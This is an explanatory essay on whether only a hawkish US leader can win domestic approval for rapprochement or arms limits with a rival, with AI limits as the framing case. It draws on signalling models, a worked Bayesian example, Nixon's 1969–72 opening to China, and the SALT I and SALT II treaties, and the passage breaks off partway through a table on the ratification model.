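# Whether only a hawkish US administration could sell arms limits with a rival

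## What the claim says and why a hawk's word might count for more

The American political saying "Only Nixon could go to China" means that a leader known for toughness can make an agreement with an enemy that a conciliatory leader could not, because people at home trust the tough leader not to give too much away. Richard Nixon, a Republican president who had built his career on fighting communism, flew to Beijing in February 1972 to meet Mao Zedong, the head of a communist state that Washington did not recognise. Commentators have since applied the phrase to Ronald Reagan's arms treaty with the Soviet Union and to Menachem Begin's return of the Sinai peninsula to Egypt. With Donald Trump and Xi Jinping talking about AI in 2026, it is also relevant to AI limits, which are restrictions that states agree to place on developing or using advanced AI. These range from rules on military use to a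 halt on superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability).

A hawk is a leader known to favour confrontation or military strength over compromise with a rival, while a dove is known to favour cooperation and compromise. Both words describe a reputation, so what a leader privately wants matters here only to the extent that the public has guessed it. A hawk who proposes arms cuts, or a dove who proposes an arms build-up, is playing against type, which means adopting the opposite of the policy people expect from the leader's reputation.

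The argument concerns two kinds of policy, rapprochement and arms limits. Rapprochement is the establishment of better working relations between former rivals, short of friendship. The political scientist Michael Goldfien (2025) notes in *To Agree or Not to Agree* that it may produce no more than a cold peace. Arms limits are caps, cuts or bans on weapons that rivals agree to observe. Rapprochement can go a long way without a vote in Congress, as Nixon's trip did, but an arms treaty needs the Senate's consent. Under the US Constitution, the president negotiates and signs a treaty but can ratify it only after two thirds of the senators present have voted to consent. If all 100 senators vote, that takes 67 votes, so the outcome depends on the pivotal senator, whose vote decides whether the treaty reaches two thirds.

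### Where the saying comes from

The earliest version on record comes from Nixon, speaking about himself. On 15 April 1971, ten months before his visit to China, he telephoned Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser. An American table-tennis team was touring China at the time, and Kissinger had just talked to a *Newsweek* reporter. Nixon hoped that Kissinger had "mentioned the fact no Democrat could have done it", and explained, "frankly, the hawks trust me." Kissinger assured him that he had. *Richard Nixon and Henry A. Kissinger on 15 April 1971*, the University of Virginia Press edition of the transcript, traces the whole notion to that month. So the claim began as a line that the White House was giving the press when, as Nixon remarked in the same call, the United States had no relations with China.

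In December 1971 Mike Mansfield, the Senate's Democratic leader, told *U.S. News & World Report* that only a Republican, "perhaps only a Nixon", could have made the break and survived it politically. Mansfield said he had heard the remark before. Later writers took up his version, according to the Wilson Center's *No, Not Only Nixon Could Go to China*, a historian's essay for the fiftieth anniversary of the trip. When Nixon met Mao on 21 February 1972, Mao said he liked rightists. Nixon replied that in America, at least for the moment, "those on the right can do what those on the left talk about", according to the record of the talk made available by the University of Southern California (USC).

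The exact wording seems to have no single author. Fred Shapiro, then editing a dictionary of quotations at Yale, called it proverbial in *Only Nixon could go to China* (2001), a note to a linguists' mailing list, and doubted that anyone would trace an author. The oldest newspaper use he could find dated from December 1984. Many people know the line from a 1991 *Star Trek* film, in which Mr Spock calls it an old Vulcan proverb.

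Scholars took up the puzzle when Reagan became a second case. In May 1988 the columnist Russell Baker asked in the *New York Times* why it seemed to take a president who had made his name attacking communists to improve relations with them. That year the political scientist Miroslav Nincic published an article on American policy towards the Soviet Union and what he called the "politics of opposites". He argued that Americans wanted both strength and peace in dealings with Moscow and looked for whichever the president seemed likely to neglect, so a hawk gained approval by being conciliatory and a dove by being firm.

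Voters in that account are correcting a balance, and they learn nothing about the enemy or the agreement. Goldfien credits Kenneth Schultz, another political scientist, with the related point that a hawk who turns to diplomacy is moving towards the centre, where the median voter sits. Both explanations differ from the one economists worked out in the 1990s, in which the hawk's proposal changes what voters believe about the deal itself. All three predict that voters will approve of a hawk who makes peace, so approval alone cannot show which is right.

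### Three claims under one phrase

People who repeat the saying may mean quite different things by it, and evidence for one meaning is often poor evidence for another.

Taken literally, the saying means that only a hawk can do it, so a single dove who succeeds disproves it. The Wilson Center essay rejects it even for Nixon's trip to China, which gave the saying its name, because other American politicians also wanted to engage China and one of them would have gone if Nixon had not. The economists who modelled the effect did not treat it as a general law either. Alex Cukierman and Mariano Tommasi, whose model is discussed below, name Margaret Thatcher's privatisations as an obvious counterexample, since a right-wing leader carried out a large right-wing reform. Tyler Cowen, who wrote another of the models with Daniel Sutter, concedes in Marginal Revolution's *Candidate selection in an "only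 Nixon can go to China" world* (2013) that the effect does not always operate. Chairman Mao, he points out, did not deregulate the Chinese economy, though Deng Xiaoping, who did, had been a hardliner in his day.

A more modest claim is that the same arms agreement wins more support, or has a better chance of approval, when a hawk proposes it. The hawk's advantage is the extra domestic support that a conciliatory policy gets because a hawk rather than a dove proposes it. Measuring it requires holding the agreement fixed and changing only the proposer. Historical comparisons can't do this, since Nixon's agreements and Jimmy Carter's had different terms and came at different times. A survey can, but it has to ask people about invented presidents.

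The third claim is that a hawk can get arms limits approved with fewer concessions. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018) argue in *The Ratification Premium* that a dovish president can get a treaty through by winning the endorsement of well-informed legislators, usually in exchange for extra spending on weapons the treaty doesn't limit. If the third claim is true, a tally of treaties approved and rejected may show no difference between hawks and doves, because the dove's disadvantage lies in the extra spending. Anyone who relied on the tally would wrongly conclude that a president's reputation doesn't matter.

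### A proposal as evidence

The economists' argument starts from the fact that a president has intelligence reports and specialist advisers and voters do not, so voters cannot check for themselves whether an agreement with a rival is safe. They do know roughly which way the president leans, and can use that to judge why the president proposed the agreement. A dove might propose one because the evidence for it is good, or simply because doves like agreements, and voters cannot tell which. Hawks do not share that liking, so a hawk's proposal is more likely to be based on good evidence. The credibility gap is the doubt a dove faces because voters suspect that a dove would sign even an unsafe deal.

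The logic goes back to Randall Calvert's *The Value of Biased Information* (1985), which showed that a rational decision maker whose advisers have imperfect knowledge sometimes does better to consult one with a known bias than a neutral one. Suppose a minister is already inclined to reject a deal. A neutral adviser's lukewarm yes may not be enough to change the minister's mind. An adviser who dislikes deals as much as the minister does will nearly always advise rejection, so if that adviser recommends acceptance, the minister has a strong reason to switch. Calvert derived this from utility maximisation alone, without assuming that the biased adviser is cheaper to consult or more pleasant to listen to. Marissa Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applied the argument to foreign policy, where leaders who answer for their mistakes have most to gain from an unexpected warning.

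Calvert's result fits the Nixon story if a wary voter replaces the minister and the president replaces the adviser. It also implies that the story fails if the president would reject a deal whatever the facts, because advice that never varies is useless to the voter, or if the voter already favours the deal and doesn't need a converted sceptic to persuade them.

#### Cukierman and Tommasi's model

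In *When Does It Take a Nixon to Go to China?*, Cukierman and Tommasi (1998) turned this into a theory of elections and policy. They mainly wanted to explain why populists such as Carlos Menem in Argentina had carried out free-market reforms, and they treated "steps towards peace by 'hawks'" as a parallel. Their 1995 draft sets out two versions of the model, and the simpler one, a vote on a single proposal, shows what the effect depends on.

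In that version, policy is a point on a line, with the present policy at 0, a concession to the rival at −x and a tougher policy at +x. Each person has an ideal point and suffers a loss equal to the distance between it and the adopted policy. The ideal point is the sum of a fixed leaning, which is c for a hawk, −c for a dove and 0 for the median voter, and a shift, γ, which is the same for everyone and represents the state of the world. With probability p, γ is −a, and concessions have become worthwhile for nearly everyone because the rival will give a great deal in return. With the same probability, γ is +a, and a tougher policy has become worthwhile for nearly everyone. Otherwise γ is 0. The president observes γ and makes a proposal. Voters see only the proposal and who made it, then accept or reject it.

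A hawk in this game proposes the tougher line in ordinary times and when toughness is warranted, and proposes a concession only when γ is −a. Voters can work this out, so when a hawk proposes a concession they know it is warranted and approve it. A dove proposes the concession both when γ is −a and in ordinary times, so the chance that a dove's concession is warranted is p/(1 − p). If p is 0.2, that chance is one in four, and voters turn the concession down, even when the dove is right. Cukierman and Tommasi compare this to crying wolf.

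The result needs three conditions, and each describes a situation in which the hawk's advantage disappears if the condition fails:

- a − c must exceed x/2. The change in the world must be large enough to overcome the hawk's own distaste for concessions. Otherwise the hawk never proposes one.
- c must exceed x/2. Leanings must be strong enough for a dove to want the concession even in ordinary times. A mild dove, who would leave policy alone unless the evidence changed, gives voters the same certainty as a hawk does.
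- p must be below 1/3. Occasions that truly call for concessions must be rare. At p = 1/3 a dove's proposal is as likely to be right as wrong, and above it voters accept concessions from either kind of president. In that case, the draft says, "anyone could implement any policy".

The literal claim is true in this game, since only the hawk can get the concession approved when all the conditions hold. In the other version, an incumbent announces a policy and then faces an election. There, hawks are more likely to carry out large concessions and doves small ones, and only at the far extremes is the unlikely party the only one that can act. For arms control, this suggests that a modest adjustment to an existing treaty should not need a hawk, while a break with decades of policy might.

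In the election version, a hawk who compromises also runs a risk that the saying leaves out. Moving closer to the centre gains votes, but voters may also infer from the move that the times favour compromise, in which case they may as well elect the dove. The hawk gains overall only when parties' own positions, which shift with internal politics, vary more than the state of the world does, because voters then read a change of policy mainly as a change in the party. If the world varies more, the move loses votes. The electoral gain in this version therefore comes largely from the hawk's move to the centre, which puts the theory closer to Nincic and Schultz than its reputation as a pure information theory suggests. Cukierman and Tommasi add that reversals become likelier when the ideological distance between the parties is small and when politicians care a great deal about holding office. *Policy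 Reversal* (Moen and Riis, 2010) later presented a related election model, in which a government's choice of policy reveals both its own preferences and the circumstances it faces, and reversals can occur in equilibrium there too.

Nixon told Kissinger that the hawks trusted him. The draft describes a different mechanism, and probably a sturdier one. In its example of a country trading land for peace, extreme hawks might go on opposing concessions even if everyone knew the facts, and a hawkish leader can win over the voters between the extremes. The draft lists Begin and Anwar Sadat of Egypt as examples and then, "stretching the application", Nixon himself.

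#### Information and values

Cowen and Sutter (1998), in *Why Only Nixon Could Go to China*, distinguish disputes over information, where people who knew the facts could all agree on a policy, from disputes over values, where no facts would bring agreement. The other models lack this distinction. Cowen and Sutter assume that politicians can tell which kind of dispute they face but voters cannot, and that politicians care about both the policy and re-election. Under those assumptions, only a right-wing president can credibly signal that a left-wing policy is desirable. The signal can work if citizens vote retrospectively, that is, if they judge a president on past conduct and its results.

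An arms treaty raises both kinds of question. Whether inspectors could detect cheating is a matter of information, but whether the United States should sign anything with a government it regards as evil is mostly a matter of values. A hawk's signature is evidence on the first question but not the second, and a voter who objects to the rival on principle may conclude only that the hawk has changed sides.

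All these models depend on the leader knowing more than the people whose consent the leader needs. Goldfien argues that this limits where they apply. In many dictatorships, the people who can remove a leader are senior officials who know foreign affairs as well as the leader does, so a hawk has nothing special to reveal to them. He argues that the hawk's advantage should be strongest where voters can reward or remove a leader. Evidence from economic policy offers some support. Cukierman and Tommasi cite a comparison of 13 cases in which right-wing governments had carried out market reforms in only three, and two of those three were the military dictatorships of Chile and South Korea. But the sample is small, and a list of successful reformers does not show how often each kind of government tried.

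The US Senate falls between Goldfien's two audiences. Senators face voters, but some also read classified intelligence and question the negotiators in closed session. A pivotal senator who has seen the president's evidence learns little from the president's reputation. The other senators have to take someone's word, though not necessarily the president's.

### An illustrative calculation

An example with invented numbers shows how large the effect could be and its downside. Suppose voters initially think a possible arms deal has a 0.4 chance of being safe. The president knows more than they do, but not everything. A hawkish president proposes the deal with probability 0.5 if it is safe and 0.05 if it is unsafe. A dovish president proposes it with probability 0.95 if it is safe and 0.6 if it is unsafe.

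Voters can apply Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief on new evidence, by comparing the ways a proposal could have come about. Under the hawk, the probability that the deal is safe and the president proposes it is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20. The probability that it is unsafe and the president proposes it anyway is 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03. Voters who see a proposal should therefore put the probability that the deal is safe at 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.03), or 0.87. For the dove, the corresponding figures are 0.38 and 0.36, which give 0.51.

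| | Hawk | Dove |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a proposal if the deal is safe | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Chance of a proposal if the deal is unsafe | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Deal is safe and the president proposes it | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| Deal is unsafe and the president proposes it | 0.03 | 0.36 |
| Voters' belief that a proposed deal is safe | 0.87 | 0.51 |

The hawk does better in the last row of the table but worse in the third. The dove puts forward a safe deal 38% of the time, compared with 20% for the hawk, who passes up half of all safe deals.

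Both effects arise because a hawk demands strong evidence before proposing anything, which screens out nearly all the unsafe deals but also many of the safe ones. If a slightly softer hawk proposed a safe deal with probability 0.8 and an unsafe one with probability 0.25, safe deals would reach the table 32% of the time, but voters' belief that a proposed deal is safe would drop from 0.87 to 0.68. A hawk softened all the way would have the same figures as the dove. A hawk who never proposed anything would have a perfect reputation but no deal to use it on. Only sharper judgement improves both figures together. A president who proposed 95% of safe deals and only 5% of unsafe ones would raise voters' belief to 0.93, whether hawk or dove.

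Which president delivers more safe agreements then depends on how much proof the pivotal senator wants. Suppose the senator will vote yes only if the deal is at least 70% likely to be safe, and has no evidence except the president's proposal. The hawk gets safe deals approved 20% of the time and the dove gets none. If the senator requires only 50%, he approves whatever either president proposes, and the dove delivers nearly twice as many safe deals as the hawk but twelve times as many unsafe ones. A dove who faces the stricter senator can still look for other proof, such as the support of a hawkish colleague who has read the intelligence. If that persuades the senator, the dove's eagerness is an advantage again. Goldfien describes this as a trade-off between credibility, which hawks have, and motivation, which doves have.

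The example also works in reverse. If the dove studies the evidence and decides against a deal, voters should put the chance that it was safe at about 0.08. If the hawk decides against it, they should put it at 0.26, since hawks turn down many good deals. On this logic, a dove is more credible than a hawk when warning the country that a rival cannot be trusted.

### Whether the reputation survives its use

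The argument depends on voters being confident that the president is a hawk, but every conciliatory proposal gives them a reason to doubt it. A hawk who keeps signing agreements with a rival will eventually look like a dove, and voters who notice the pattern will stop treating the proposals as evidence that arms limits are worthwhile.

The same invented numbers show how fast this could happen. Suppose voters are 90% sure that the president is a real hawk, and the only other possibility is that he is a dove in disguise, who behaves like the dove in the table. After he proposes one deal, they think it is safe with probability 0.78, compared with 0.87 if they were certain he was a hawk, and they are now only 74% sure that he is one. If he proposes a second, unrelated deal, they think it is safe with probability 0.68. For a third, the probability is 0.59, and by then they think there is a 79%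 chance that he is a dove. The calculation leaves out what voters might learn from watching the earlier deals succeed or fail, which could slow the decline or speed it up.

Cukierman and Tommasi allow for part of this, since voters in their published model are unsure of both the incumbent's ideology and the state of the world. They argue that the effect arises for large policy changes that circumstances seldom justify, so their theory does not cover a leader who constantly acts out of character. That is a fair reply for a single dramatic act such as a first visit to Beijing, but a weaker one for arms control, where one treaty tends to lead to negotiations for the next.

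If hawks really do find it easier to make peace, a politician who wants agreements has a reason to campaign as a hawk, and voters who understand this should discount tough talk. Their best protection is a record too long and too demanding to fake. Nixon's went back to the 1940s, when he pursued the accused Soviet spy Alger Hiss as a young congressman, and few people could suppose that he had spent more than twenty years pretending to be a hawk. A reputation made in one campaign would be much weaker evidence. Even a long record is most persuasive the first time a hawk departs from it, so one who wants to sell several agreements would do well to begin with the hardest.

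## Nixon's opening to China, 1969–1972

When Nixon took office in January 1969, the United States had spent almost twenty years trying to isolate the People's Republic of China. Washington instead recognised the government of Chiang Kai-shek, who had lost the Chinese civil war in 1949 and retreated to Taiwan. It worked to keep Beijing out of the United Nations, where Chiang's diplomats held China's seat, and barred Americans from trading with or travelling to the mainland.

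### A hawk with few promises to break

Nobody disputes Nixon's record as an anticommunist, but historians differ over how much of it concerned China. *The Week That Changed the World* (Watson 2009), a study of Nixon's speeches, describes him as the leader of anti-China feeling among Republicans while he was in Congress and then Eisenhower's vice president. *With Fear and Favor* (Crean 2017), a history of the change in China policy, finds less evidence of this. Nixon had made his name hunting communists at home and, unusually for a Californian politician, had kept his distance from Chiang's cause. His statements about China were routine for the time. In 1954 he blamed the communist victory on the Democrats' weakness, and in 1961 he dismissed talk of a "two China policy" as defeatist. He therefore had a hawk's reputation but few specific statements about China to take back.

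Chiang's American supporters relied on Nixon's reputation. Marvin Liebman ran the Committee of One Million, the main organisation in the China lobby, which campaigned against any dealings with Beijing. In June 1968 he wrote, "I know that Nixon is with us on China." Nixon wrote "Good" on a draft speech the Committee sent his campaign, but he never gave it.

By then he was already considering a change. Carlos Romulo, a Philippine diplomat, had advised him in 1966 and again in 1967 to go to China if he became president. The Nixon Foundation recounts that in October 1967 Nixon published an article in *Foreign Affairs* that called for bringing China out of its "angry isolation". Hardly anyone saw it as a sign that he might change policy, and a campaign aide even sent Liebman a copy, thinking it showed Nixon's support for the existing policy. On 1 February 1969, less than two weeks after his inauguration,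 Nixon told Kissinger to privately encourage the idea that the administration was exploring rapprochement, but to keep it out of the newspapers.

Nixon wanted an opening to China before he had a president's access to intelligence. His case therefore does not fit well with the argument that a hawk's proposal is good evidence because the hawk dislikes making it. Voters who saw his trip as a sceptic's reluctant conclusion were judging him by a reputation that was out of date on China.

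### From secret messages to the Shanghai Communiqué

Nixon began with small steps he could take on his own authority. In July 1969 his administration made it easier for scholars, journalists and some others to travel to China, and let American travellers buy up to $100 worth of Chinese goods. He also told Beijing, through the leaders of Romania and Pakistan, that he wanted to talk. In February 1970 a Chinese diplomat in Warsaw, where the two countries' representatives had met on and off since the 1950s, suggested a meeting at a higher level. The American invasion of Cambodia that spring led Beijing to suspend the Warsaw talks.

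The breakthrough came in April 1971, when China invited the American table-tennis team and Zhou Enlai, the Chinese premier, sent a message through Pakistan on 21 April offering to receive an envoy. Kissinger flew secretly from Pakistan to Beijing in July. On 15 July Nixon announced on television that he would visit China.

Nixon visited China from 21 to 28 February 1972. At the end of the visit, the two governments issued the Shanghai Communiqué, which set out their disagreements and committed them to work towards normal relations. The *New York Times*, quoted in The Diplomat's *Easing China-US Tensions* (2021), called it "an agreement to disagree about a great many things". Both governments renounced hegemony in the Asia-Pacific region. The United States acknowledged that Chinese on both sides of the strait regarded Taiwan as part of China, and it promised to reduce its forces on the island.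 It did not recognise Beijing. According to the same essay, Nixon had told his hosts that he could not do so formally within the next year and a half.

Neither government limited its weapons or accepted inspections as part of the opening to China. The Shanghai Communiqué was not a treaty, so it needed no Senate vote. Nixon's trip is therefore much stronger evidence about whether the public and his own party would tolerate a conciliatory move by a hawk than about whether 67 senators would have consented to an arms agreement.

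The closest thing to a test in Congress came in the summer of 1969. *Congress, China and the Cold War* (Coyer, 2013), a thesis based largely on congressional papers, describes how Nixon needed conservative votes for an export bill and a missile-defence system, and feared that even slight concessions on trade with China would lose them. When an aide sounded out Karl Mundt, a conservative senator and old colleague of Nixon's, Mundt "hit the ceiling" and predicted a revolt. Nixon postponed the trade measures, then changed his mind and announced them. Conservatives stayed quiet, but the step was very small and did not require them to publicly endorse anything.

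### How Americans received it

On 14 April 1971, while the table-tennis players were still in China, Nixon told his aide Charles Colson that the White House had polled the question and that people were simply against Communist China. The recording is in Clayton Dube's documentary chronology of the trip for the University of Southern California. Yet in a telephone poll on 20 and 21 July, days after Nixon announced the visit, the Opinion Research Corporation found that 67% of Americans, and 78% of those aged 18 to 20, thought it a "good thing". Nixon's approval among people under 30 was 57%, up from 46% in June, although the pollsters warned the White House that the sample of young people was too small to rely on.

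Earlier polls make it doubtful that Nixon, as a hawk, converted a hostile public. In the spring of 1966, with a Democrat in the White House, 56% of Americans said they would favour admitting Beijing to the UN if that would improve relations. A Harris poll published that June found 57% for diplomatic recognition and 43% against. The wording of the UN question encouraged people to say yes by mentioning a benefit, and neither survey asked the same question as the July 1971 poll, so the difference between the results does not measure Nixon's effect. Still, majorities supported some kind of opening five years before he announced one. Kissinger noted in March 1971 that opinion had moved sharply between 1966 and 1970, "without any leadership from anybody".

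Pollsters asked Americans both before and after Nixon announced his trip whether China or the Soviet Union was the greater threat to world peace. Crean reports that Americans had named China by a wide margin since the early 1960s, and still did a month after Nixon's broadcast. They approved of the trip even though their opinion of China had not improved. Crean suggests they approved out of fear, because they expected China to grow powerful and wanted to start talking before it did. He concedes that no survey covered both the threat and rapprochement, so nobody can check whether the same people held both views. If he is right, this fear would have helped a dove who went to Beijing as well as a hawk.

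Support for the trip did not extend to sacrificing Taiwan. Nixon's announced policy was to seat both Beijing and Taiwan at the UN, and on 13 October 1971 the White House received a petition from 336 members of the House of Representatives against expelling Taiwan. On 25 October the General Assembly voted 76 to 35 to seat Beijing and expel Taiwan, with the United States against. The Senate then defeated the annual foreign aid bill for the first time since the programme began in the 1940s, partly out of anger at the vote.

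#### Opposition from the right

Some conservatives attacked Nixon at once. John Schmitz, a Republican congressman from California, accused him of "surrendering to international Communism". Governor George Wallace of Alabama, who had run against Nixon in 1968, suspected a stunt to distract people from inflation and the price of pork chops. At the end of July William F. Buckley, the editor of *National Review*, and ten other prominent conservatives announced that they were suspending their support for the president. They had other complaints about his foreign policy, but Buckley told Kissinger that China had been the catalyst.

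John Ashbrook, a Republican congressman from Ohio, was the most persistent critic. The day after the broadcast he admitted in his diary that the reaction had been "generally good", though he found the trip ridiculous. After Taiwan lost its UN seat he wrote that there was "just no way to trust him anymore". Ashbrook ran against Nixon in the 1972 Republican primaries and lost heavily. China was only part of his case, since he and other conservatives also disliked Nixon's domestic policies and his dealings with Moscow.

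Nixon told Kissinger that the hawks trusted him, and he was right about some of them. Reagan, then governor of California, warned a conservative youth organisation in September 1971 not to oppose the trip. After a briefing by Kissinger, aides to the evangelist Billy Graham said they backed the policy "one hundred per cent". The extreme hawks remained opposed while others came to accept the policy, much as Cukierman and Tommasi predict in their draft.

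#### Support from Democrats

Mansfield and his Republican counterpart in the Senate, Hugh Scott, sponsored a resolution in support of the visit. Senator Edward Kennedy had been the loudest voice for a new China policy, but he said nothing for several days and issued a statement of support only after Colson pointed out his silence to newspaper columnists. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to John F. Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson, told Kissinger, "I am jealous." Nixon later recalled that most of his supporters were Democrats, who tempered their praise by speculating about his political motives. Many of them had been demanding the policy for years, so they could hardly attack it.

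### Whether the ground had already moved

Coyer argues that Nixon followed a course Congress had already set. In 1965 and 1966 a House subcommittee under Clement Zablocki and the Senate Foreign Relations Committee under William Fulbright, both Democrats, held hearings at which specialists questioned the policy of isolating China. More than half of Americans knew of Fulbright's hearings, which were televised. They produced the phrase "containment without isolation", which soon became a slogan for reformers. By 1969 even Richard Russell, a conservative Democratic senator who four years earlier had advocated using nuclear weapons against China, favoured opening communications.

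The China lobby meanwhile lost most of its strength. In the late 1950s the Committee of One Million had claimed as many as 349 supporters in Congress, but by 1969 its letterhead listed only seven. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since a member could support the Committee without appearing on its letterhead, but other evidence also points to a decline. The Committee stopped polling Congress after 1966 because it feared finding that it had lost its majority, and by 1971 it was spending 79% of its contributions on raising more. Its organiser, Marvin Liebman, had left in 1968 to become a theatrical producer.

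Nixon also faced competition from Democrats. Edward Kennedy called in March 1969 for American troops to leave Taiwan, and several Democratic senators were seeking visas for China. In April 1971 Zhou invited Mansfield before he had invited anyone from the White House. "We don't want any senators over there, by God", Nixon told Kissinger, and he arranged for Pakistan's president to suggest to Zhou that visits by other politicians should wait. In the same month he told Kissinger that no Democrat could have made the opening to China. The two remarks are not strictly contradictory, because a senator could share the credit for an opening without taking responsibility for the policy. Still, Nixon evidently worried more that another politician would get to China first than that he would be unable to sell the trip.

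The Sino-Soviet split is the usual explanation for the opening, and it accounts well for China's side. After Chinese and Soviet troops fought on their border in March 1969, China had good reason to want better relations with the United States. The split explains less about Nixon, who had given Kissinger his instructions a month before the fighting began. Crean concludes that the split determined when the United States acted, but not its decision to act. Either way, China's fear of the Soviet Union would have given any president the same opportunity.

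Coyer argues persuasively that the risk was smaller than Nixon and Kissinger later claimed, but it probably had not vanished, because people who wanted change still saw it at the time. When senators and scholars sympathetic to an opening met in California in January 1969, most thought the public was not ready for a major shift. Representative Don Edwards warned that most of his colleagues would lose support among their constituents if they called for more than freer trade and travel. Coyer also acknowledges that Nixon's attention to conservatives increased their support. A week after the announcement, for example, Kissinger told a group of conservative congressmen that they could trust Nixon's ability to deal with communists.

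Nixon's opening to China is a problem for the idea that a hawk's support for an agreement shows its terms are sound, because his reputation helped him hide concessions from the people who trusted him to limit them. Nixon was telling members of Congress that he would not abandon Taiwan, but Kissinger had already promised Zhou in Beijing that the United States would gradually withdraw its forces from the island and would not support its independence. Kissinger had added that the administration expected the mainland to absorb Taiwan eventually and was prepared to see Taiwan expelled from the UN. He asked Zhou to keep these decisions confidential because Nixon had not discussed them with Congress. Coyer judges that even most liberals would have refused to go so far.

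Edward Kennedy, a dove, declined to make a concession similar to Kissinger's. In September 1971 he went to Ottawa to ask the Chinese ambassador for an invitation to visit China. According to Jerome Cohen, a law professor who went with him, Kennedy could have been invited and reached China before Nixon if he had publicly declared that Taiwan was legally part of China and should return to it. Kennedy refused to endorse reunification unless most people on the island wanted it. The comparison is imperfect, because Kissinger made his concessions in secret, whereas the Chinese wanted a public statement from Kennedy.

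### Whether Humphrey could have gone

Hubert Humphrey, Johnson's vice president, narrowly lost the 1968 election to Nixon. He probably would have wanted to improve relations with China. He had helped popularise "containment without isolation" in 1966, and the 1968 Democratic platform proposed changes to the rules on trade and travel. Any claim about whether he could have visited Beijing as president is an inference from mixed evidence.

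A Democratic president would have been helped by the same polls and the same weakened China lobby as Nixon, and by a Congress run by his own party. Beijing's invitation to Mansfield suggests that it was also willing to deal with Democrats, although Chinese officials may have been using one party to put pressure on the other.

James Thomson, who had pressed for a new China policy from inside the Kennedy and Johnson administrations, took the opposite view. In an article published in October 1970, he argued that Nixon alone had the credentials to act boldly without political damage at home, namely "Republicanism, conservatism, and anti-communism". Thomson had good reason to wish that Democrats could do it, and he wrote before anyone knew how the public would react, so his opinion deserves more weight than those offered after the event. He sent the article to Kissinger, who thanked him and promised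 to pass it to his staff. The idea had therefore reached the White House from a Democrat six months before the telephone call in which Nixon claimed it as his own. Robert Newman, a scholar of political rhetoric whom Watson quotes, later also argued that only someone immune to the charge of being soft on communism could have exchanged pleasantries in Beijing.

Johnson's presidency is the closest thing to a real test of whether a Democrat could have opened relations with China. In July 1966, after the hearings, he spoke on television of lowering barriers to contact with China, and neither Congress nor the press objected, but he then did very little. As late as March 1968, a State Department official advised against easing the travel ban, arguing that conservatives would oppose it. But Johnson was fighting a war in Vietnam that he justified partly as a way to contain China, and his secretary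 of state, Dean Rusk, blocked most proposals for change. China was also in the middle of the Cultural Revolution, Mao's violent campaign against supposed enemies within the party and society, and seemed unlikely to respond. Johnson's caution therefore does not show what a Democrat could have done in 1971.

Kreps, Saunders and Schultz take a middle position, writing that Humphrey could have gone to China, "but his ticket would have been more expensive". This seems the most plausible answer, though it rests on their general theory rather than on evidence about Humphrey. If he had gone, Reagan and much of the Republican leadership would probably have joined Buckley and Ashbrook in opposing the trip, since Nixon would not have been in the White House to restrain them. The obvious way to quieten these critics would have been to give Taiwan a firm public guarantee, but Beijing might then have withdrawn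 the invitation.

### What Nixon left to Carter

In July 1971 Kissinger had also told Zhou that the United States would establish full relations within the first two years of Nixon's second term. Nixon resigned over the Watergate scandal in August 1974 without having done so, and his Republican successor, Gerald Ford, did not establish full relations either. Jimmy Carter, a Democrat, established them on 1 January 1979. To do so, he withdrew recognition from Taiwan and gave notice that the United States would end its defence treaty with the island, steps that Nixon had avoided in public.

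Congress responded that spring with the Taiwan Relations Act, which gave unofficial relations with the island a legal basis and provided for the sale of defensive arms. Coyer describes normalisation as divisive and says the administration had bypassed Congress to achieve it.

Carter's success rules out the literal claim that only a hawk could make peace with Beijing. One can still argue that a hawk had to begin the process, and that Carter had an easier time because Americans had seen Nixon shake hands with Mao seven years before. The Act is not clear evidence of the extra concessions at home that Kreps, Saunders and Schultz expect a dove to make, because Congress had supported Taiwan under Nixon too and might well have demanded the same guarantees from a Republican who broke off relations with the island.

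## SALT I under Nixon and SALT II under Carter

Three months after he left Beijing, Nixon went to Moscow and signed the first agreements with the Soviet Union to limit long-range nuclear weapons. The agreements are known as SALT I, after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. Carter signed SALT II in Vienna in June 1979, after negotiations that Nixon and Ford had begun. Both presidents dealt with the same Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, and limited the same kinds of missile. The Senate approved SALT I almost unanimously but never voted on SALT II.

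SALT I under Nixon and SALT II under Carter are probably the closest historical case to a controlled comparison between a hawk and a dove. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz use them, along with a later pair of treaties signed by George W. Bush and Barack Obama, to support a model of the concessions presidents make to win the Senate's consent. The model's prediction is narrower than the claim that only a hawk like Nixon could sell arms limits.

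### Which presidents need an endorsement

The game in *The Ratification Premium* has three American players: the president, the pivotal senator and an endorser. The endorser is a well-informed legislator, usually hawkish, whose support signals to colleagues that a deal is safe. The rival will either carry out its side of the treaty (the good state of the world) or keep its weapons while the United States cuts (the bad state). The president and the endorser know which state holds, but the pivotal senator does not.

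Each player weighs security against everything else the country could buy. If the United States devotes a share *m* of its resources to the military and the rival devotes a share *r*, a player's payoff is

(1 − *m*) + *g* × *m* / (*m* + *r*)

The first term is what remains for civilian uses. The fraction is America's share of whatever the two countries are competing for abroad, and *g* is how much the player values that share. Hawks have a high *g* and doves a low one.

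To see where the credibility gap comes from, suppose both countries spend 10% of their resources on the military and a treaty would cut both to 5%.

| | *g* | No treaty | Treaty, rival complies | Treaty, rival cheats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dove | 0.2 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.02 |
| Pivotal senator | 0.4 | 1.10 | 1.15 | 1.08 |
| Hawk | 0.9 | 1.35 | 1.40 | 1.25 |

The senator, the hawk and the dove all gain from a treaty if the rival complies. If the rival cheats, the senator and the hawk are worse off than without one, but the dove still gains because it values the money saved more than the influence lost. A senator therefore cannot tell from this dove's signature whether the rival will comply.

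Now suppose the rival will go down to 5% only if the United States goes down to 3.5%. Even if the rival complied, the hawk's payoff would be 1.34, slightly worse than with no treaty, so a hawkish president would refuse. The pivotal senator's payoff would be 1.13, so the Senate would approve this safe treaty, but the president would never submit it.

The model sorts presidents into five types by the cuts they are willing to make.

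| Type of president | Cuts the president would make | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | Too few to satisfy the rival, even if the deal is safe | No treaty |
| Moderate hawk | The rival's minimum, but only if the deal is safe | The Senate approves the minimum cuts |
| Moderate | More than the minimum, within what the pivotal senator accepts, and only if the deal is safe | The Senate approves the president's preferred cuts |
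| Moderate dove | More than the pivotal senator accepts, but not if the deal is unsafe | The Senate approves the deepest cuts the pivotal senator accepts |
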